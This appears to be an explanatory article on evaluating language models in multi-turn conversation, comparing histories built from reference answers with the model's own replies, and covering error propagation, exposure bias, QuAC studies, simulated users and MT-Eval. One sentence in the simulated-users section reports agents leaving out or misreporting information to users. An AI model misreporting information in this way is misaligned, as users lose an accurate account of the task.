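# Gold-context and self-conditioned evaluation of language models in multi-turn conversation

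## What changes when the history is correct and when it is the model's own

In a conversation with a language model, a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The history of a turn is everything earlier in the conversation that the model receives when it replies. Many conversation benchmarks store the user's messages in advance, with a reference answer for each, so the tester has to decide which replies go into the history. In a gold-context test, the history contains the reference answers, so the model always continues from a conversation that has gone well so far. In a self-conditioned test, it contains the model's own earlier replies, including any mistakes.

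Models usually score higher with gold context than with their own earlier replies as context. The gold-self gap is the difference between the two scores on the same items. Part of the gap usually comes from early mistakes that make later replies worse, but a gap can also appear when the history contains no mistakes. A careless estimate of the damage from early mistakes also attributes to them the effect of questions that were already difficult.

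### One conversation, three histories

Take an invented example. A user asks what four nights in a hotel cost at 85 euros a night, then asks for the total after a 40-euro voucher, then asks the model to split that between two guests. The reference answers are 340, 300 and 150. Suppose the model slips on the multiplication, replies 320, and makes no other slip. A third condition, questions-only, removes the history altogether. At the last message the conditions look like this:

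| Condition | What the model sees | Its reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold context | All three messages, with 340 and 300 as the earlier replies | 150 | Correct |
| Self-conditioned | All three messages, with 320 and 280 as the earlier replies | 140 | Wrong |
| Questions-only | The request to split "that" between two guests, and nothing else | A question about the amount | Wrong |

The model subtracted and divided correctly to get 280 and 140 from the number already in the conversation. It loses the marks because the reference answers are based on 340, which never appeared in this conversation. This is about the mildest form of error propagation, in which an earlier mistake causes a later one.

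Write $Q_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $A_t$ for the model's reply, $A_t^*$ for the reference answer, and $M(\ldots)$ for the model given the text in the brackets. Then:

$$\text{Gold context:}\quad A_t \sim M(Q_1, A_1^*, \ldots, Q_{t-1}, A_{t-1}^*, Q_t)$$

$$\text{Self-conditioned:}\quad A_t \sim M(Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, Q_t)$$

$$\text{Questions-only:}\quad A_t \sim M(Q_t)$$

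At the first turn all three lines reduce to $M(Q_1)$, so any difference between the conditions has to come from later turns.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, wrote the first two lines in this form, with a reading passage added to what the model sees. They also wrote one for real conversation, where a human $H$ chooses the next message in the light of what the model has said:

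$$Q_t \sim H(Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{t-1}, A_{t-1})$$

Neither protocol reproduces that line, because the stored user messages stay the same whatever the model replies. A real user who saw 320 might have checked the sum and objected. Self-conditioned evaluation is still closer to real use than gold context.

Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, ran all three conditions on chains of questions about facts in past years. They treat questions-only as a lower bound, a check on how far a model gets when it has no idea what the conversation is about. The check matters for reading the other two scores. If a model did nearly as well on the bare question as with gold context, its replies would hardly depend on the history, and a gold-self gap on that benchmark would be a strange thing to find. (Names vary in this literature. Gold history,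 oracle history and oracle context all mean gold context, and predicted history means the self-conditioned kind.)

### Turns, final turns and whole chains

Turn accuracy is the share of scored turns with a correct reply. Final-turn accuracy is the share of conversations whose last turn is correct, and strict chain accuracy is the share in which every scored turn is correct. In the hotel example, the gold-context run gets two of the three turns right, including the last, so it passes on final-turn accuracy but fails on strict chain accuracy. The self-conditioned run fails on every measure.

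Strict chain accuracy drops fast as conversations get longer. A model that gets each turn right with probability 0.9, independently of the other turns, gets five in a row right with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule that if each of $N$ independent steps fails with probability $\varepsilon$, all of them succeed with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$.

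If a gold-context test reports that 0.59, each of the five replies followed a history that the tester had corrected, rather than the model's own earlier replies. The five replies never occurred together in one conversation, so 0.59 is not the chance that a user gets through five turns with the model.

It is less obvious which scores the repairs inflate. Assume that the model's correct replies match the reference answers word for word, and that in the self-conditioned run a single mistake makes every later reply wrong. Five turns at 0.9 then come out as follows:

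| Measure | Gold context | Self-conditioned, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Turn accuracy | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Final-turn accuracy | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Strict chain accuracy | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Correcting the history does not change strict chain accuracy. Correction only alters conversations that contain a mistake, and those have already failed the strict test. Any improvement appears only in turn accuracy and final-turn accuracy.

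The general fact behind the table is the chain rule of probability. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, use it in a benchmark that trains networks to memorise sequences of symbols. Let $E_j$ be the event that the first $j$ predictions are all correct, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be the chance of a mistake at step $j$ given that everything before it was correct. Then

$$\Pr(E_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1-\varepsilon_j), \qquad 1-\Pr(E_k) \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \varepsilon_j .$$

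The identity holds without assuming independence. With five steps and every $\varepsilon_j$ at 0.1, the actual failure rate is 0.41, and the bound on the right is 0.5. Each factor in the product covers only runs with no mistakes so far, so what a model does after its first mistake doesn't affect the result. In a symbol sequence, a correct prediction is identical to the reference symbol, so the context is the same under both protocols until the model makes a mistake.

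Dialogue doesn't meet that last condition, because a correct reply can be worded in more than one way. "340" and "Four nights come to 340 euros before the voucher" are equally right, but the model may answer the next question differently depending on which one is in the history. The step errors $\varepsilon_j$, and therefore the strict chain scores, can differ between the protocols even in a conversation with no mistakes. Unscored turns can also make the scores differ. Atri and colleagues don't score the first turn of each chain, because its question names the year and so doesn't test whether the model can retain it. If the model's first reply is wrong, it stays in the history of the self-conditioned run. Gold context replaces it, and the chain can still count as complete, so the repairs do raise strict chain accuracy on a benchmark built this way.

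The figure of 0.59 also assumes that turns succeed or fail independently, which real data violate in both directions. Conversations differ in difficulty, which raises the strict score. If a model gets every turn right in half of the conversations and 80% of turns right in the other half, its turn accuracy is still 0.9 but its strict chain accuracy is 0.66. Success rates on long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal, can fall below what independence predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, independence predicts $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes this gap to agents tending to persist in an error once they have gone wrong. That explanation is incomplete if every stage has to succeed, because behaviour after a failed stage can't change the result.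 The later stages must also have been harder for agents that were still on track.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. The average includes both steps that follow a mistake and steps that don't, so the drop could come from earlier mistakes causing later ones, from harder steps late in the task, or from both.

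### Splitting the gold-self gap

To take the gap apart, a tester needs both scores on the same items, where an item is one scored turn together with the messages before it. The tester then sorts the items by what happened in the self-conditioned run. Let $e$ be the share of items for which the model's own history contains at least one error. Let $G$ and $S$ be accuracy under gold context and under self-conditioned evaluation, with $c$ for the items whose own history is error-free and $w$ for the rest. Each overall score is a weighted average:

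$$G = (1-e)\,G_c + e\,G_w, \qquad S = (1-e)\,S_c + e\,S_w$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G - S = (1-e)(G_c - S_c) + e\,(G_w - S_w).$$

The subscripts on $G$ are easy to misread. The gold run never shows the model a faulty history, so $G_w$ is the model's accuracy, with a perfect history, on those items where its own history would have contained an error. Some invented numbers:

| Items | Share | Gold | Self | Difference | Contribution to the gap |
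|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history error-free | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| Own history contains an error | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.078 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.666 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

More than two fifths of this gap comes from items on which the model had made no mistake. Differences in wording and format can cause this, as can the demonstration effect, in which correct earlier replies help the model by serving as worked examples of the task. A correct reply can also differ from the reference in a way that makes the next question unclear. Li and colleagues examined follow-up questions whose pronouns or phrases no longer referred to anything once the model's own answers were in the history. In 37.0% of these cases, the model's previous answer was correct but different from the reference.

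The effect of the model's own errors is measured against $G_w$, its accuracy on the affected items when the history is correct. In the example, $G_w$ is 0.66 and accuracy after the model's own errors is 0.40. With 30% of items affected, the errors contribute $0.30 \times (0.66 - 0.40) = 0.078$ to the overall loss. Using the overall gold score of 0.80 as the baseline would instead give $0.30 \times (0.80 - 0.40) = 0.12$. That figure is too high because models make their mistakes in harder conversations, where later questions also tend to be harder. Correcting the history would not recover the extra 0.042.

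A comparison within the self-conditioned run alone has the same problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of medical dialogues, divides the rate of wrong answers after a wrong turn by the rate after a correct turn and calls the result an amplification factor. A similar ratio in the invented numbers is 0.60 to 0.22, or 2.7. But the gold run has error rates of 0.34 and 0.14 on the same two groups of items, a ratio of 2.4, even though its history contains no errors to amplify. A high ratio shows that the model's error rate isn't uniform, but the cause could be that some conversations are harder than others.

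Even the 0.078 is an upper estimate of how much the errors contributed to the gap, assuming that a history in the model's own wording never helps. The items with errors also had histories in the model's own words and format. If that alone lowered their scores by 0.08, as it did for the error-free items, the errors account for a difference of 0.18 on these items, and for 0.054 of the gap. The decomposition doesn't show whether the drop is the same on hard items. Finding out requires an experiment that changes the error and keeps the rest of the history fixed. The same kind of experiment would test for a self-conditioning effect, in which errors in a model's history make new errors more likely.

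The 0.26 also does not carry over to other items. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in models' written reasoning and labelled 21,238 continuations. The models carried the error forward in 27.8% of them, corrected it in 26.9% and silently bypassed it in 45.3%. They carried the same five kinds of error forward 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, than on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Within BBH, the rate ranged from 16.2% on one task to 96.8% on another. So a given error probably does more harm on hard items, where models also make more errors, and $G_w - S_w$ measures the loss on only those items. A tester who planted the same errors in easy conversations should expect a smaller loss.

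These analyses require records for each item, because the gap between the overall scores of 0.80 and 0.666 could come entirely from errors in the history or not at all from them. They also require the same items in both runs. Atri and colleagues ran the self-conditioned condition on only a subset of their chains, because each reply has to wait for the one before it. The difference between their overall scores therefore reflects some change of questions as well as the change of history.

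In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the user messages from finished conversations, replaced every earlier model reply with a neutral acknowledgement, and compared the final replies conversation by conversation. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the user's messages stay fixed, as they do with gold context, the comparison excludes any effect the replacements would have had on the final reply by changing what the user said.

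### The training problem behind the two tests

Researchers met this problem in training well before anyone tested chatbots. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, can learn to write by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. In teacher forcing, the trainer always feeds the network the true previous word, even when the network would have chosen another. The name comes from Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, though the technique was already common by then. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes this as training on the "gold history" of each word. After training, the network writes on its own, and there is no true previous word to feed it.

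Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the name exposure bias to this mismatch between training on only real text and generating from the network's own predictions. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained that an early mistake can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it is likely to make another.

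Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the two kinds of history. Before each word, the trainer chooses at random whether the network receives the true previous word or its own prediction, with the predictions becoming more likely as training goes on. On image captions this raised BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A network trained only on its own predictions from the start scored 11.2. Replacing the network's predictions with random words gave a score of 29.2, so a small part of the gain came from disturbing the history at all.

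Ranzato and colleagues objected that the method changes the input but not the target. If the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far written "I took a walk", the next target is still "walk", so training teaches the network to write the word twice. Scoring in the hotel conversation has the same fault when the model loses a mark for subtracting 40 from 320. Self-conditioned evaluation generally has this weakness because it changes the history but keeps the original reference answers.

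Researchers also disagree somewhat about what exposure bias is. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats it as a failure to generalise, since a network that had learned well enough from true histories would cope with slightly wrong ones. On that view, teacher forcing doesn't necessarily lead to a large gap between gold-context and self-conditioned performance, so evaluators need to measure how well a given model handles its own mistakes.

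The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to steer a car or play a game by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner's errors compound because its actions determine which situations it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. A learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations an expert encounters can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on its own, rather than the $T\varepsilon$ one might expect.

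The square comes from a simple worst case, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) spells out. The first mistake falls at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a learner that never finds its way back gets that step and all the remaining ones wrong:

$$\text{expected mistakes} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\,(T-t+1)$$

For five turns at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sum is 1.31, compared with 0.5 when mistakes don't spread, which gives the turn accuracy of 0.74 above. The difference is much larger over longer sequences. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a predictor that learns with the previous correct output as its input. At an error rate of 1%, it would make about 29 mistakes in 100 outputs when running on its own outputs, compared with one if it kept receiving correct inputs.

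These are worst cases. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the learner's extra cost need grow only in proportion to $T$. The $\varepsilon$ in that guarantee is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, which corresponds to a self-conditioned score, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound corresponds to a gold-context score.

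Their training method, DAgger, directly targets the self-conditioned rate. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner actually reached, and training continues on the enlarged set. Robotics researchers still use it, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard method against compounding errors. The counterpart in a conversation test would be a new reference answer for each history the model produces (280 for the voucher question). That would address Ranzato and colleagues' objection, but someone would have to write new answers for every model.

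Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, studied the problem in conversational question answering, where a system answers a series of linked questions about a passage. Existing systems had relied on human-written answers to the earlier questions even at test time. When Mandya and colleagues replaced these with the systems' own predictions, errors compounded and performance fell significantly. Their remedy was similar to scheduled sampling but applied to whole answers instead of single words.

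## Questions about a passage: correct history misranks systems and own history breaks the questions

Mandya and colleagues found that scores fall when a system's own answers replace the human ones in the history. Their result doesn't show which of the two scores better predicts how a system will do with real users. Li and colleagues tested this by having crowd workers converse with four question-answering systems and comparing the results with both automatic tests. Language models overtook all four systems long ago, so the scores are out of date, but the problem the study exposed affects any benchmark that stores the user's messages in advance.

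### Where the gold answers came from

The conversations came from *QuAC*, a dataset that Choi, He and colleagues (2018) collected by pairing crowd workers as student and teacher. The student saw the title of a Wikipedia section and the opening paragraph of the article, and asked questions to find out what the section contained. The teacher, who could read the section, either answered by selecting a short stretch of it or marked the question as unanswerable. The student read each answer before writing the next question. The pairs produced 13,594 conversations and 98,407 questions, about a fifth of them unanswerable. In a sample of 100 questions, 86% made sense only in context, and 44% of those referred to something earlier in the conversation.

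Repeating this with a live student for every new system would be expensive, so Choi and colleagues defined the task on the stored conversations. A system receives the first $k$ questions with their $k$ reference answers and must answer question $k+1$. Every system thus gets the same question in the same context, at almost no cost. The main score is F1, which measures word overlap between the system's answer and a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Testers kept supplying reference answers when they evaluated large language models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, includes QuAC and supplies at least two earlier question-answer pairs with each question.

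On QuAC, gold answers help a system locate the next answer as well as work out what "he" or "it" means. Students tended to work through a section in order, so the next answer is usually close to the last one. Choi and colleagues tested a baseline that ignored the wording of the question and guessed from the position of the previous answer. It scored 31.5, compared with 15.6 for a random sentence. Their best system rose from 50.2 without context to 60.1 when they marked the previous two answers in the passage. Adding the text of earlier questions did not help in early trials, so most of the benefit probably came from knowing where the correct answers were. A system that used its own answers instead would have the wrong places marked whenever those answers were wrong.

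### Three ways of ranking four systems

Li and colleagues chose systems that use the history differently. BERT, the simplest, is a general-purpose language network that received the last two turns with the question and passage. GraphFlow adds a network that models the links between question, history and passage, and HAM learns which earlier turns to attend to. ExCorD, the best system on QuAC at the time, learned partly from questions rewritten to make sense on their own.

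The workers asked each system 8 to 12 questions about a passage they couldn't see, then read the passage and marked the answers. These marks were unreliable because workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking whether the passage held an answer, and to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. Two more people therefore checked each conversation. They decided whether each question was answerable before seeing the system's reply, and the majority verdict of the three people was used. The final collection has 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs.

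| System | Gold history (F1) | Own history (F1) | Gold-self gap | People (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 8.6 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 15.3 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 8.2 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 6.5 | 87.9 |

F1 and accuracy are different scales, so only the order of the systems can be compared. The human evaluation figures are higher partly because people accept good answers that match none of the references. Evaluation with gold history ranks GraphFlow above BERT, while people ranked BERT higher. Evaluation with the systems' own history gives the same order as people for all four systems. With gold history, ExCorD also scores 2.3 points higher than HAM, though people found almost no difference between them.

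The reversal between BERT and GraphFlow is less certain than it looks. With about 3,700 questions per system, a difference of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 0.9, even if every question is treated as independent. People also asked the two systems different questions, and 34.6% of BERT's were unanswerable, compared with only 20.6% of GraphFlow's. Li and colleagues attribute this to GraphFlow seldom declining to answer, since any answer, right or wrong, gives the questioner something to follow up.

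This matters because the systems had opposite strengths. BERT recognised 95.2% of the unanswerable questions and GraphFlow 72.5%, but on answerable questions GraphFlow scored 83.2% and BERT 75.9%. If people had asked both systems unanswerable questions at QuAC's rate of 20.2%, with the same success rates, GraphFlow would have scored 81.0% and BERT 79.8%. So BERT's lead depends on its users having asked more unanswerable questions. That is a real consequence of using BERT, but it means the human evaluation didn't compare the systems on the same mix of questions.

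The answerable questions alone give better evidence of misranking. On these, GraphFlow ranks first of the four systems with gold history, 0.2 points ahead of ExCorD. With its own history it ranks third, 4.7 points behind ExCorD, and people also place it third, 2.1 points behind. GraphFlow evidently gained more from correct history than the others. Some of that gain was on unanswerable questions, of which it identified 59.3% with gold history and only 33.0% with its own. Perhaps the "cannot answer" replies in the gold history prompted it to give more of them, though no experiment isolated this effect.

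In *Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Historical Answers*, Fang, Hung and colleagues (2022) used a harder version of QuAC, in which the system must first find the right passage in Wikipedia. F1 was 42.3 with gold answers in the history and 38.4 with the system's own. The share of conversations in which every answer reached human level was very slightly lower with gold answers, at 1.03% against 1.16%. So few conversations passed that this difference means little, but one would expect a strict whole-conversation score to show no gain from gold answers.

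### Follow-up questions to answers nobody gave

Using a system's own history produced a ranking closer to people's, but it can make questions invalid. The student wrote each question in reply to the teacher's answer, so the question may no longer fit when the system's answer replaces the teacher's. Li and colleagues read 100 conversations with ExCorD's answers in the history and judged 23% of the questions invalid.

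In 44.0% of the invalid questions, a pronoun or phrase had lost its referent. One student asked for the first song by the band Frenzal Rhomb, learned that it was "Punch in the Face", and then asked "How did it fare?" ExCorD had replied to the first question that it could not answer, so "it" in the second question referred to nothing.

Another 39.1% were incoherent because they mentioned something absent from the conversation. In one example, a student asked whether Billy Graham became a chaplain. The teacher answered that he contracted mumps, and the student then asked whether he retired after the diagnosis. ExCorD had instead picked out a sentence about his recuperation in Florida that didn't mention mumps. A reader with the passage could still answer the second question, but no user would have asked it after ExCorD's answer.

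The remaining 16.9% still made sense but had a different correct answer. When asked for other interesting aspects of a section on the band Testament, the teacher chose the return of Steve Di Giorgio, while ExCorD chose the departure of the bassist Greg Christian. The student then asked what happened after "this change in crew". The reference answer concerns Di Giorgio's return, so a system that correctly describes what followed Christian's departure loses marks.

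The question about Christian was open, so ExCorD's answer was as good as the teacher's. Such cases are common: 37.0% of lost referents followed a correct but different answer, and another 13.6% arose because the teacher's answer was longer and the next question depended on the extra part. Only about half of the lost referents followed a wrong answer or a mistaken "cannot answer". The rest came from asking a stored question in a conversation that had taken another acceptable course, and the gold-self gap includes their effect along with that of the system's mistakes.

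### Rewriting the broken questions

Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions with lost referents automatically. They used a coreference resolver, a program that works out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the resolver on the current question with the gold answers in the history, and note what each pronoun or descriptive phrase refers to.
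2. Run it again with the system's own answers in the history.
3. Compare the two lists. If they have the same length and the matching entries share at least one word, keep the question. The loose match allows for answers such as "elderly Chinese lady" where the reference has "An elderly Chinese lady and a little boy".
4. Otherwise, replace the pronoun or phrase with the name from the gold history, and use the new question both as the system's input and in the history of later turns.

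Rewriting would turn "How did it fare?" into a question about how "Punch in the Face" fared. This makes the question answerable again, but it also gives the system the song title it had failed to find, so own history with rewriting still includes a little of the gold history.

In a manual check, 72% of the questions the detector flagged were invalid (precision), and it caught 72% of the invalid questions (recall). Many false alarms involved pronouns for the passage's main character, where a rewrite does little harm. Of the questions it correctly flagged, 68% were rewritten correctly. Most of the failed rewrites were ungrammatical, such as "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

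The repair hardly changed the scores. F1 rose from 61.2 to 61.9 for ExCorD and from 57.2 to 57.3 for HAM, and it fell from 54.6 to 54.5 for BERT and from 49.6 to 48.2 for GraphFlow. Invalid questions could still be harmful, because the method fixes so few of them. Lost referents affect about 10% of all questions. If the detector finds 72% of those and correctly rewrites 68% of the ones it finds, it repairs about 5% of all questions. Even if invalid questions caused all of ExCorD's 6.5-point loss, repairs on that scale would recover about 1.4 points, compared with the actual gain of 0.7.

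Li and colleagues also replaced the flagged questions with versions that people had written to stand alone, but all four systems scored slightly lower than with the automatic rewrites. The human versions were longer and included extra details. In a question about a cricketer's other notable matches, for example, the added words "besides on 9 November 2009" led the system to a wrong answer about a tour later in 2009.

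Rewriting ranked the systems in the same order as people did. Li and colleagues also compared the systems two at a time on each passage, checking whether the automatic test and the human evaluation favoured the same one. Rewriting agreed with people most often for most pairs and gold history agreed least often, but no method reached 70% agreement (chance is about 50%). Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human verdicts, which are based on a few conversations per passage.

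### Simulated users

A simulated user, usually a language model instructed to play the user, avoids stored questions by writing each new message in response to the system's actual reply. *Let the LLMs Talk* (Abbasiantaeb, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the QuAC setting this way, with GPT-4 as both student and teacher. If the teacher found no answer, the program prompted the student to try something else, such as a more general question or another aspect of the topic.

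The simulated student adapted to the answers, but its questions differed from those of human students. It asked 4,005 questions in 334 conversations, while human students asked 2,498 in 342. Its questions were longer and more detailed, and they jumped around the section more. 37% of them went unanswered, compared with 17% for human students. A system's score with such a student would partly reflect these differences.

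A simulator that follows each reply freely has the same problem as the human evaluation, since every system gets different questions. TREC iKAT, a yearly competition for conversational search systems, deals with this by giving the simulator a fixed list of points to cover in its own words. *TREC iKAT 2025* (Aliannejadi, Lupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of five points, such as how roasting affects the taste of coffee. For each point, the simulator writes a message and grades the system's reply from 0 to 5. If the grade is above 3, it goes to the next point. Otherwise it gives feedback and rephrases, up to three times, before moving on. The 2026 competition also varied the user's behaviour, such as their patience or command of the language, while keeping the information need fixed (Hui, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *RALI@iKAT 2026*).

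In this design the simulator's judgement affects where the conversation goes, so if it accepts a wrong answer, it moves on where a careful user would have objected. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns of simulated users that sound natural but approve faulty work or overlook an important requirement. Simulators can also make the conversation itself confusing. In a debating task described by Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues in *User Simulation in Practice* (2025), the simulator sometimes stated its opening view too unclearly for systems to identify which side to oppose. At other times it switched sides midway, and the assessors had to decide whether the system's next reply was coherent. Gohsen and colleagues recommend generating each conversation several times, preferably with different simulators.

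Simulators can also make the test too easy. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, found that a language model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, who left out much of what the earlier conversation had already supplied. A message that spells everything out can be understood without the history, so such a simulator removes much of what a multi-turn test is meant to measure. Where real users' queries retrieved little, the simulator overestimated the quality of the search results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling it to be brief reduced the error only to 0.087, while training a model on real users' messages reduced it to 0.014, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

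The same bias appears in tests of agents, models that carry out tasks for a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Agents also fail in different ways with simulated users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they left out or misreported information in 31.4% of cases with simulated users and in 12.2% to 23.6% of cases with people, depending on the group.

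Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, avoid the simulator's errors in most of their tasks by replacing it with a fixed program. The model asks the questions, and the program looks up the value of each fact the model requests, so an unhelpful or muddled reply can't cause a failure. But the tester has to list every relevant fact in advance, which is feasible for a logic puzzle and much harder when a student wants to know what else is interesting about a band.

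## Task benchmarks where correct history also teaches the task

On QuAC, a stored question can stop making sense once a system gives its own answer to the previous one. Many newer benchmarks largely avoid this problem because the user works through a series of tasks, and most requests are clear regardless of the model's earlier replies. On these benchmarks, the gold-self gap can include the demonstration effect as well as the harm from the model's own mistakes, because the correct replies in the gold history serve as worked examples.

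### Four kinds of conversation

*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) contains 168 conversations of four kinds, with a total of 1,170 turns. In recollection, the user sets a rule at the start, such as beginning every reply with the letter "o", and then asks unrelated questions. In a second version, the model sorts documents into 13 categories. In expansion, the user supplies a document and asks for seven different things in turn, such as a translation, a summary and a list of its adjectives. In refinement, the user sets one task and adds a constraint at each turn. In follow-up, the user asks about the model's last reply.

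For the first three kinds, Kwan and colleagues ran five models from 2023 with two histories, one containing the model's own replies and the other containing GPT-4 replies that people had checked. GPT-4 also graded most of the results from 1 to 10, while simple rules checked recollection. The recollection scores below are for the version with a rule.

| Model | Recollection, gold | Recollection, own | Expansion, gold | Expansion, own | Refinement, gold | Refinement, own |
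|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.89 | 9.71 | 9.20 | 9.07 | 7.86 | 7.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 7.32 | 4.64 | 6.87 | 6.70 | 7.15 | 6.37 |
| Qwen-14B | 7.00 | 4.43 | 7.63 | 7.58 | 6.95 | 6.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.29 | 5.25 | 7.02 | 6.98 | 7.38 | 6.58 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.11 | 3.21 | 7.47 | 7.42 | 7.17 | 6.77 |

On recollection, Mixtral more than doubles its score with gold history, while GPT-4 gains only 0.18. On expansion, no model gains more than 0.17. Kwan and colleagues attribute the gains partly to gold history stopping error propagation, and they say GPT-4 gains so little because it makes the fewest errors. The other cause they give is that gold replies serve as examples. They think this helps little on expansion because the earlier replies there are examples of other tasks.

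Both observations could be explained by either the removal of errors or the addition of examples. GPT-4 had little room to improve on recollection, and since it had written the gold replies, its two histories must have been similar. On expansion, the history contains no examples of the current task, but earlier errors also do little harm, since a bad translation doesn't make the next summary wrong. Replacing a faulty reply both removes an error and adds an example, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

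In recollection tasks, it isn't clear that removing the model's earlier errors and giving it correct examples are separate effects. For example, a user who wants every reply to begin with "o" asks for a product description of a paint set, then asks whether a vegan diet is healthier. The description matters to the second reply only because it follows or breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule, it does harm by setting a bad example.

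Refinement errors are different because each reply builds on the last one. Kwan and colleagues often saw a model pick the wrong paragraph at the first turn and then apply every later constraint to it. Gold history prevents this, but it also supplies part of the answer. In one conversation, the user asks for the adjectives and nouns in a passage, then only those beginning with "e", "m" or "o", then the same words in alphabetical order. With gold history, the model only has to sort a correct list at the third request.

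On the recollection task, gold history mostly returned the models to the level they reached with no history. When Kwan and colleagues put the rule and the question in a single message, Mixtral scored 6.93, close to its 7.11 with gold history. The other models' gold-history scores were also within 0.9 of their single-message scores, some above and some below. Gold history may still have taught the models something, because the rule can be ten turns back in a conversation, and correct examples could compensate if the model forgets it.

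### Wrong labels in the history

Kwan and colleagues directly tested how the examples affect accuracy on the document-sorting task. They gave a model four or nine earlier documents, each with a category, and asked it to classify one more. The categories were either correct or random. Two further conditions used correct categories, but the earlier documents either included none from the current document's category or all came from a single other category. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the models' scores in the ordinary benchmark run (own replies) for comparison.

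| Model | No history | Own replies | Correct | Correct, current category left out | One other category | Random, turn 5 | Random, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 75 | 79 | 81 | 84 | 70 | 62 | 28 |
| Qwen-14B | 94 | 80 | 94 | 95 | 86 | 68 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 94 | 92 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88 | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 60 | 54 |

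Correct examples raise accuracy by up to 7 points compared with no history, though Qwen gains nothing. The benchmark has only 100 documents for this task, so differences of a few points could be chance. Leaving documents in the current category out of the history makes almost no difference, so the models weren't just copying the label of a similar document. When every earlier document belongs to one other category, Vicuna and Qwen do clearly worse, perhaps because they tend to repeat the label they have seen most.

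Random labels do far more damage. Vicuna's accuracy falls to 62% after four random labels and to 28% after nine, even though no document's category depends on the documents before it. If the model had learned only the answer format from its examples, its accuracy would not have fallen, because random labels show the format just as well. Kwan and colleagues point out that this contradicts an earlier finding by Min and colleagues that random labels in examples do little harm.

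The fall from turn 5 to turn 10 shows that nine bad examples do more harm than four. The paper calls it a sign of error propagation, but the testers chose all the labels in these histories, so none of the model's own mistakes could feed into later ones. The share of wrong labels is also much higher than in normal use. With 13 categories, a random label is nearly always wrong, whereas Vicuna's own labels were wrong about a fifth of the time.

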